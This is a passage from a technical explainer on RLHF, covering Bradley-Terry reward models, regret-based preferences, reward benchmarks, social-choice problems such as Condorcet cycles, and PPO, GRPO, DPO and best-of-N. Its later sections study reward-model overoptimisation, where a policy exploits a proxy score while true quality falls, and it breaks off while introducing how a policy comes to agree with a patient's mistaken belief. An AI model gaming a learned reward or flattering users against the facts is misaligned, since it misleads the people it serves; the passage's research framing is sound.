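Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets. In each test, the reward model chose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. If all the disagreement among InstructGPT's annotators were error, their error rate would be about 16%, which is in the range where classifiers did better. However, the experiment used reward models in place of human annotators and generated the wrong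 labels with a formula that makes errors more likely for close pairs. It therefore covers random mistakes, but not those that most people share, such as when they prefer a worse answer because it is fluent.

The defence works well for picking a winner from a batch. It is weaker for the reinforcement learning step, where the size of the gaps between scores matters. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), as Raheja and Pochhi set out, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1 and B leads A by 1 point, training raises B's probability relative to A's by a factor of 2.7. If B leads by 5 points, the order is the same but the factor is 148. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore produce quite different policies.

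### Outcomes or decisions

All of this assumes that people judge a response by how good it is. When they judge a series of actions, "how good" can mean at least two things. Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up its rewards, so a clip is good if good things happen during it. Knox and colleagues suggest that people respond more to *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available at that point.

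In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another clip, a car swerves to avoid a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip is better if only what happens on screen counts, because nothing has gone wrong yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. A lottery win is the reverse of the swerve, a good outcome from a decision that was bad on average.

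To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a simple delivery game. A van moves around a grid, losing points for each step, gaining 50 at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty people passed the checks and gave 1,812 preferences between short clips. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the outcome model, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the choice a person made, and the outcome model about 54%. The regret model describes people's choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. With large amounts of data, both models led to near-optimal driving.

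The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues note that people are less likely to do this where they lack expertise, which suggests the model would suit expert annotators best. For example, a senior doctor reviewing a case can approve of a decision that turned out badly.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by outcomes, the algorithm learns the *advantage* of each action rather than a reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). An action's advantage is how it compares with the best alternative.

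Instead of changing the preference model, a developer can try to get people to judge in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). In each experiment, the researchers nudged one group towards judging by outcome and another towards judging by regret, and kept a third as a control.

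| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards outcome? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to work it out themselves | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in the delivery game, then tested in a spaceship game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

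Showing annotators the true reward is impractical, since a developer who could do that wouldn't need annotators. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a further experiment, with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, neither new wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, meant to make people weigh where the van ended up, significantly shifted their preferences towards regret instead.

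The groups of nine and ten people are small, and the tests treat each preference as a separate observation although each person made about 50, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. People trained to judge by outcome followed the outcome model more closely, but the reward learned from their choices was worse than the one learned from the control group's. This is a reason to doubt that training annotators will fix RLHF. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the result to the arbitrary constant.

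They acknowledge that the distinction mostly disappears for chatbots, because annotators usually judge one response at a time, which counts as a single action. It could return as developers train models on long tasks with many steps. The finding about wording may apply sooner, since asking the clinician which answer she prefers could produce different data from asking which shows better clinical judgment, and the formula will fit a score to either.

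### How accurate reward models are

The standard test of a reward model gives it pairs of responses whose ranking is already known and counts how often it scores the better one higher. The leading models in a table from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) score around 93% on the original RewardBench, a widely used set of such pairs.

That figure makes reward models look better than they are. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 93.1% on the old test and 73.1% on the new one. Part of the drop comes from the format. A model that judges 93% of pairs correctly would rate the good response above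 all three others only about 81% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The rest of the drop presumably reflects harder material.

The best model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1% overall. It reached 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*, which a short program can check perfectly.

The test also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and both well above a wrong answer. These questions check the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The best overall model scored 81.2% on them.

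Wang and colleagues compared reward models on five benchmarks in September 2026. The highest average was 76.9%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model that outputs one number. Their own model, which outputs a spread of scores, averaged 66.2%. A single-score model trained on the same data averaged 62.3%, but differences in training data and base model evidently matter more than the form of the output. The AI judges in the comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a 2025 model built for grading, so the results don't show how well today's best models would judge.

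On the part of the comparison that uses ordinary people's preferences, the top score was 70.6%. This is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other, about 73%. The datasets differ, but a reward model can't predict preferences much better than people predict one another's unless it knows whose preference it is predicting. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests judgments tailored to individual users, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

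High accuracy in a reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer test track performance well when the reward model picks the best of several responses. But in reinforcement learning, they found that results can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy come from different model families, even if the reward model scores well on the test.

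## When people disagree or prefer in circles

RLHF fits one reward function to the choices of many people. Even if each person's preferences are transitive, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, the group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose three clinicians compare three new answers to the ibuprofen question, all of which mention the kidney risk. Each clinician judges by only one quality.

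| Clinician | Judges by | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Thoroughness | A, B, C |
| Second | Warmth | B, C, A |
| Third | Brevity | C, A, B |

Suppose that, of three raters, two prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. A single person could have the same circular preferences by judging answers on three qualities and always preferring the one that is better on two of them.

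Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. No three scores can reproduce these choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins two times in three must score about 0.69 higher than the other, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08. But score gaps around a loop always add up to zero, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

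According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), when no scores fit the data exactly, training settles on those whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities. Here, the three answers get equal scores, although none of the clinicians considers them equally good. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, which gives an average loss of 0.69, against 0.64 for a model that predicted the true win rates. The difference is small enough that a developer who watched only the loss could easily miss the cycle.

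### How a single score settles disagreement

Most disagreements don't form a cycle, and in those cases the fitted scores favour some people's preferences over others'. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

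Take five clinicians this time. Three rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average win rate and the highest score. The reward model predicts that A will beat B 42% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time.

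This happens because each recorded choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. These changes balance only when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has better predicted odds against every opponent, so the response with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B because of its 3–2 majority. So the weak responses in a dataset can determine which of the strong ones the policy learns to produce.

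B may be a reasonable choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five clinicians rank A last. The problem is that the developer probably never chose this rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone intended it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about minorities with a lot at stake. In their example, a college-admissions assistant learns from customers who are mostly well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which helps most customers slightly and harms a few badly. Pairwise data doesn't record how much a choice mattered to the person making it, so it can't show this difference.

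Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so A would win. Paid annotators rarely know enough about one another's views to try this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

### What pairs can't reveal

Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The group then splits evenly on every pair. So does a second group in which half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. A developer who sees only anonymous pairwise comparisons can't tell the two groups apart, however many comparisons they collect. But the natural compromise is B in the first group and C in the second, because those are everyone's second choices.

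Asking each annotator to rank all three answers would settle the matter. Raheja and Pochhi cite the general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences. OpenAI's annotators did rank several responses at a time, but a loss that breaks each ranking into pairs doesn't use the extra information.

Recording who made each choice also helps, since several linked comparisons by one person can contain as much information as a ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without such a record, no estimator in a very broad class can reliably recover how much people differ in how strongly they prefer one response over another. The class includes the usual approach of minimising a loss over the data.

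Even on a single pair, noise and real disagreement can look the same, and a forced choice can hide the lack of any preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these cases, and that two additions to the data can. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts:

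(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

Here τ measures how much people's stable preferences differ. It is 0 if everyone has the same preference with the same strength, and 1 if people split into two equal groups that always choose opposite responses. If different annotators disagreed on a pair 27% of the time and individuals contradicted themselves 15% of the time, stable differences between people would account for 12 of the 27 percentage points.

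The formula assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, once their leanings are accounted for. Annotators who remember their first answer will contradict themselves less often, so the formula will overestimate lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data built to match their assumptions.

### Two standards that a score can fail

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward models by standards from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. One standard, *Pareto optimality*, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. Another, *pairwise majority consistency*, requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does so. The example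 of the five clinicians shows how the second standard can fail, since the majorities give the ranking A, B, C and the fitted scores give B, A, C.

A reward model that can give any response any score doesn't contradict a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues studied *linear* reward models, which can only score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that fitting one with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with almost any other convex loss, can violate both standards.

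*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with a small example. In a medical version, the two features could be detail and safety, with every clinician giving safety twice the weight of detail. Answer X has 1 unit more detail than answer Y and is equally safe. Answer Z has 0.01 units less detail than Y and 0.01 units more safety, so every clinician slightly prefers Z to Y.

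If the total size of the reward model's weights is capped, the best fit puts nearly all of the weight on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve X and detail accounts for almost all of the difference in both. Z then scores below Y, even though everyone prefers Z. Real training may have no explicit cap, but disagreement among annotators has a similar effect, because a large gap between two scores greatly increases the loss whenever some annotators choose the other way.

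A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitable limits on their weights. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The proofs use constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often a real reward model scores one response above another that everyone prefers.

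Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity standard matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then mean that the answer that is better on every principle gets the lower score.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **A different voting rule.** Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards for linear rewards. It fills the ranking from the top, starting with responses that win the most pairwise majorities, and skips any placement that a linear reward couldn't produce or that would overrule a unanimous preference. It isn't a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into the way developers train reward models.
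- **Better-balanced comparisons.** Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality returns for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all have the same length. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling within the loss. Even coverage may require them to reweight comparisons or collect more. Majority consistency can still fail.
- **Majority weights.** Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe a 2025 method by Xiao and colleagues that weights the Bradley-Terry loss by which side has the majority. With the five clinicians, A then has two wins, B one and C none. The method meets both standards, but only for reward models that can assign any scores.
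- **Corrections for individual responses.** Nasipuri and colleagues let each response have its own adjustment on top of a linear score, and find the smallest adjustments that satisfy the standards. New responses have no adjustment, so a second version of the method also tries to make the linear part violate the standards as little as possible. On a dataset with labels for each annotator, it committed 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

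Majority consistency has its own drawback, which Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. If two camps want different things, the reward must entirely follow the larger one, so a camp whose support falls from 51% to 49% loses all its influence on the reward. Many developers would presumably prefer a compromise between the two camps.

### Giving up the single score

The alternatives to ordinary Bradley-Terry training give different results for the two groups of clinicians:

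| What the developer learns | Three clinicians in a cycle | Five clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry score | Three-way tie | B |
| One score fitted to majorities | Three-way tie | A |
| A preference function, used to find a Nash equilibrium | Each answer a third of the time | A |
| A separate score for each type of clinician | Each clinician's favourite | A for three, B for two |

Munos and colleagues proposed the preference function in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle exactly. The developer then treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing on its own.

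In the cycle, a policy that always gave A would lose two times in three to one that always gave C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always picks it. A KL penalty would weaken both results. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the unpenalised solution matches a voting rule known since the 1980s as maximal lotteries.

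Random variation seems harmless when the answers differ in tone, but less so when they recommend different doses. The method can also override minority preferences, since a response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative would be chosen every time. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that Nash learning averages over people, so a response that some love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. Their version gives bad outcomes extra weight, and in their tests it improved safety without a statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

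A preference function can also require more computation than an ordinary reward model. To rank 500 responses with a reward model, a developer computes 500 scores. Comparing every pair with a preference function would take 124,750 predictions.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that drawback by giving each response an ordinary score and a short list of extra numbers. In the simplest case, the extra numbers place each response on a circle. A response gains an advantage over those up to half a turn ahead of it and a disadvantage against those behind. Three responses spaced evenly round the circle form a cycle, with each beating the next.

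An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only the extra numbers. On a single circle, no response can beat all three members of such a cycle, because they can't all lie within half a turn ahead of it. Huang and colleagues prove that using more numbers helps, but that for any fixed quantity of them, there is still some cycle whose members no response can beat all at once. Including the ordinary score solves this, because a response with a large enough score beats everything in the cycle.

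Their design improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23% with a small language model, Gemma-2B-it. This is weak evidence that the design captures cycles in human preferences, because most of the benchmark's questions have a response that is simply better, and the improvement was especially clear on questions with several equally good answers.

Distributional models output a spread of scores, as Wang and colleagues' network does. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that predicts an average and a spread, and another that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. They tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with no labels in the mixed data to show which were which. In the first version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, a sign that something unrecorded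 was affecting the choices.

The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The second distributional version did worse, at 32.1%, but the rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of its range of likely scores. The benefit therefore came from penalising responses that did badly by one of the two criteria. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. A wide range doesn't show why the scores vary, however, because careless annotators could also produce one.

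Mixture models assume the data comes from a few types of annotator and learn a score for each type. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a similar idea to choices made by language models, and found two consistent sets of preferences behind answers that looked cyclic when combined. With people, the approach needs rankings or a record of who chose what. The developer also has to decide which type's score to use for a new user, or how to combine the scores, and combining them brings back the original problem.

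### How common cycles are

The available counts of circular preferences come mostly from AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of comparisons between long answers, GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in at least a quarter of cases. These AI models are older, and their rates may differ a lot from people's.

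Comparable figures for people seem to be missing, both for individuals and for pooled annotators. Huang and colleagues write that human preferences often exhibit cyclic patterns, but they cite older work, including a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Ordinary RLHF data can't easily show how common these cycles are. To detect a cycle in one person's preferences, a developer needs that person's choices on all three pairs among three responses, and most responses appear in only one comparison. If annotators rank the responses in a list, they can't record a cycle at all.

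Pooled data provide indirect evidence. Dong and colleagues fitted scores to three real datasets, covering jokes (Jester), sushi (Sushi) and chatbot answers (MT-Bench). Giving the scoring model more features to distinguish the items increased the part of the error that no single score could remove. It also reduced other errors, and the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But their measure also counts cases like that of the five clinicians, where the win rates don't fit the formula even though the majorities form no cycle.

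As a rough guide, if three annotators each ranked three responses at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle one time in 18. With a very large number of annotators, the chance would be about 9%. A cycle among any particular three responses is therefore fairly unlikely even when annotators' preferences have nothing in common. But 500 responses to one prompt contain more than 20 million sets of three, so at least one cycle is almost certain. A cycle matters much less if it involves only poor responses that the policy should avoid anyway.

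### When one score is enough

If more than half of annotators share the same ranking, the majority follows that ranking on every pair, so majority preferences can't form a cycle. The fitted scores may still differ from that ranking, as they did when three of the five clinicians agreed. With evenly spread comparisons, a favourite is certain to get the top score only if more than two-thirds of annotators rank it first when there are three responses, or more than 90% when there are ten. These thresholds are set by the worst case, in which the minority ranks the favourite last and nearly everyone ranks the same runner-up highly.

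Milder disagreement does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response, the scores rank responses by their average value to people. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that Nash learning gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF when preferences fit a single score, and nearly the same policy when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. In one method of computing the equilibrium, the first step roughly reproduces RLHF, and the cyclic part affects the result only from the second step onward.

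*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced the family of models that led Wang and colleagues' comparison of reward models. It accepts that human preferences are often intransitive but still uses the Bradley-Terry score. Its developers look for clusters of contradictory labels, then correct or down-weight those that conflict with a trusted reward model. They report 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The results suggest that much of the inconsistency in preference data is noise worth removing, but the same filter would remove a minority's sincere preferences if they conflicted with the trusted model.

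A single score should therefore work well for teaching a model to mention the kidney risk, since nearly every clinician wants the warning. It is less suited to choosing among thorough, warm and brief answers that all include the warning. Different patients may need different answers, and the score depends on which clinicians the developer hired and which other answers were in the data.

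## Training the model against the learned score

If the third step of RLHF maximized only the learned score, the best policy would give the same top-scoring response to a prompt every time. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this as "preference collapse". The score is also least reliable for responses unlike those the annotators compared. The KL penalty is meant to limit both problems.

### The objective and its solution

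Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives response *y*, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the score. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses the trained policy gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β is the weight on the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further. (Some papers use β for the inverse.)

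At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no benefit. Any difference in score must therefore equal β times the difference in log(π/π₀). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution that follows:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one answer to the ibuprofen question has a starting probability of 0.1 and scores 2 points more than every other answer. At β = 1, its weight rises by a factor of e², from 0.1 to 0.74, while the other answers keep their combined weight of 0.9. Its new probability is 0.74/1.64, or 0.45. At β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴ and the probability rises to 0.86. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores.

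The formula also shows how much the penalty protects against bizarre responses. A response that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a lead of 13.8 points to become as likely as all the others combined when β = 1, but only 1.4 points when β = 0.1.

A developer can't calculate the solution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues mention in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token responses. Training algorithms therefore have to work from samples.

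### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual algorithm in early RLHF. It repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token, charging for each token that is now more likely than it was under the starting policy.
3. A value model, usually another language model of similar size, predicts the eventual reward from each point in the response. The *advantage* is how far the outcome beats that prediction. (Knox and colleagues' advantage compares an action with the best alternative; this one compares it with the average.)
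4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
5. The changed policy writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

Samples give only a noisy estimate of how to improve the policy, so step 4 has to change it a little at a time. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) restrains each update by clipping. With a limit of 20%, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it adds nothing more to the objective once its probability rises above 0.12. The KL penalty instead restrains how far the policy moves from its starting point over all the updates.

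PPO needs four models at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that much of the later work on algorithms has aimed to do without the value model. The value model is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value model with a comparison between responses. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper. A response's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss.

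PPO can approach the closed-form solution if training runs long enough and the network is flexible enough. GRPO, as published, settles somewhere else. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where it stops changing, leaving aside the clipping. They trace the difference to two features:

- **Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores.** In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether they are 5 points apart or 0.05.
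- **The penalty effectively measures the divergence in the opposite direction**, from the starting policy to the trained one.

Changing both features would restore the standard solution.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't train the policy. If the policy has a 10% chance of writing the best response on each attempt, it has a 34% chance of writing it at least once in four attempts and an 81% chance in sixteen. A larger N therefore works much like a smaller β.

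If no two responses tie, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. That gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so even a large number of samples moves the output only moderately far. The drawback is that the model has to write N responses to every question for as long as people use it.

### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed-form solution in reverse. If each set of scores leads to a particular best policy, then a policy also implies a set of scores. Rearranging the formula gives

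r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the implied scores into the usual reward-model loss:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser), with r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Training on this loss updates the policy directly, without a reward model. The developer needs a dataset of pairwise preferences and a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

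In the clinician's choice of B over A, with β at 0.1, if training doubles B's probability and halves A's, the implied gap in scores is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. That gap corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that B wins. For a prediction of 73%, B's probability has to grow by a factor of 22,000 relative to A's. In a 200-token answer, this takes a rise of only about 5% per token, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

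DPO removes the reward model but still assumes that a set of scores can explain people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy represents it, apart from an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If no set of scores fits people's choices, DPO has the same problem as a reward model.

According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO overfits more easily than PPO because its KL limit holds only at the ideal solution, not during training. They also report a theoretical result that DPO needs comparisons covering everything a policy might write, whereas PPO needs them to cover only what the best policy would write. In the original DPO experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO, so this disadvantage doesn't always show.

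The methods differ in how they treat the size of a preference. In the table, one response starts with a probability of 0.1, and all the others have the same score. The table gives that response's final probability when it outscores the others by 2 points and when it outscores them by 0.02. The GRPO figures follow from Vojnovic and Yun's analysis.

| Method | Setting | Lead of 2 points | Lead of 0.02 points |
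|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, if it reaches the solution | β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| DPO, with ample data that fits Bradley-Terry | β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| GRPO as published, very large groups | β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time, but only 50.5% of the time if the gap is 0.02. GRPO and best-of-N treat the two cases alike. This makes them robust to a badly scaled score, but a nearly even split among annotators can change the policy as much as a strong preference.

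### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is an estimate, and training against it favours responses that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this harms response quality. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored each policy's responses.

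The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

Here *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but they are unrelated to the penalty weight. Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at first, and *b* measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

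For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If quality peaked at N = 100, N would have to reach about 5 million before the whole gain disappeared. The researchers proposed this curve after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then held up to N = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to patterns that hold in the training data and break down outside it. If the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gain would be smaller than the proxy predicted, but optimising harder would still help. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, where longer answers may be better only up to a point that doesn't appear in the reward model's training data. Similarly, if every warning in the ibuprofen comparisons improved an answer, the policy might learn to list so many rare side effects that the patient overlooks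 the kidney risk.

Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, and more data generally helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle earlier, much as if the researchers had stopped it. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings, but there is good reason to doubt that the penalty could do much more, since KL measures how far a policy has moved and not whether it moved in a good direction.

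Because the experiment uses the gold model's scores as the truth, it measures the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

Later work has extended these results in several ways:

- **DPO overoptimises too.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for quality and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted DPO and similar methods. Penalising length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.
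- **More comparisons help slowly.** Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%.
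- **Better scoring reduces the damage.** Developers can combine several reward models or use deliberately pessimistic scores. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence for both, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that combining models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify a KL divergence only about 2.3 higher. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They tested it by selecting or reweighting responses from a pool of 8,192 for each test prompt, without training a policy or using human judgments.

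Another remedy is to stop partway, collect new comparisons and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in *k* rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that updates the reward model this way, mixing in 10% of the older data. It also resets the reference policy to the current one in each round, so the penalty limits movement within a round but not the total distance from where training began.

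### How a small bias grows

A policy can also go wrong even when the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly. Suppose the patient writes, "I'm sure ibuprofen is fine with my blood-pressure tablets." The starting policy agrees 20% of the time and corrects the mistake otherwise. Annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time.

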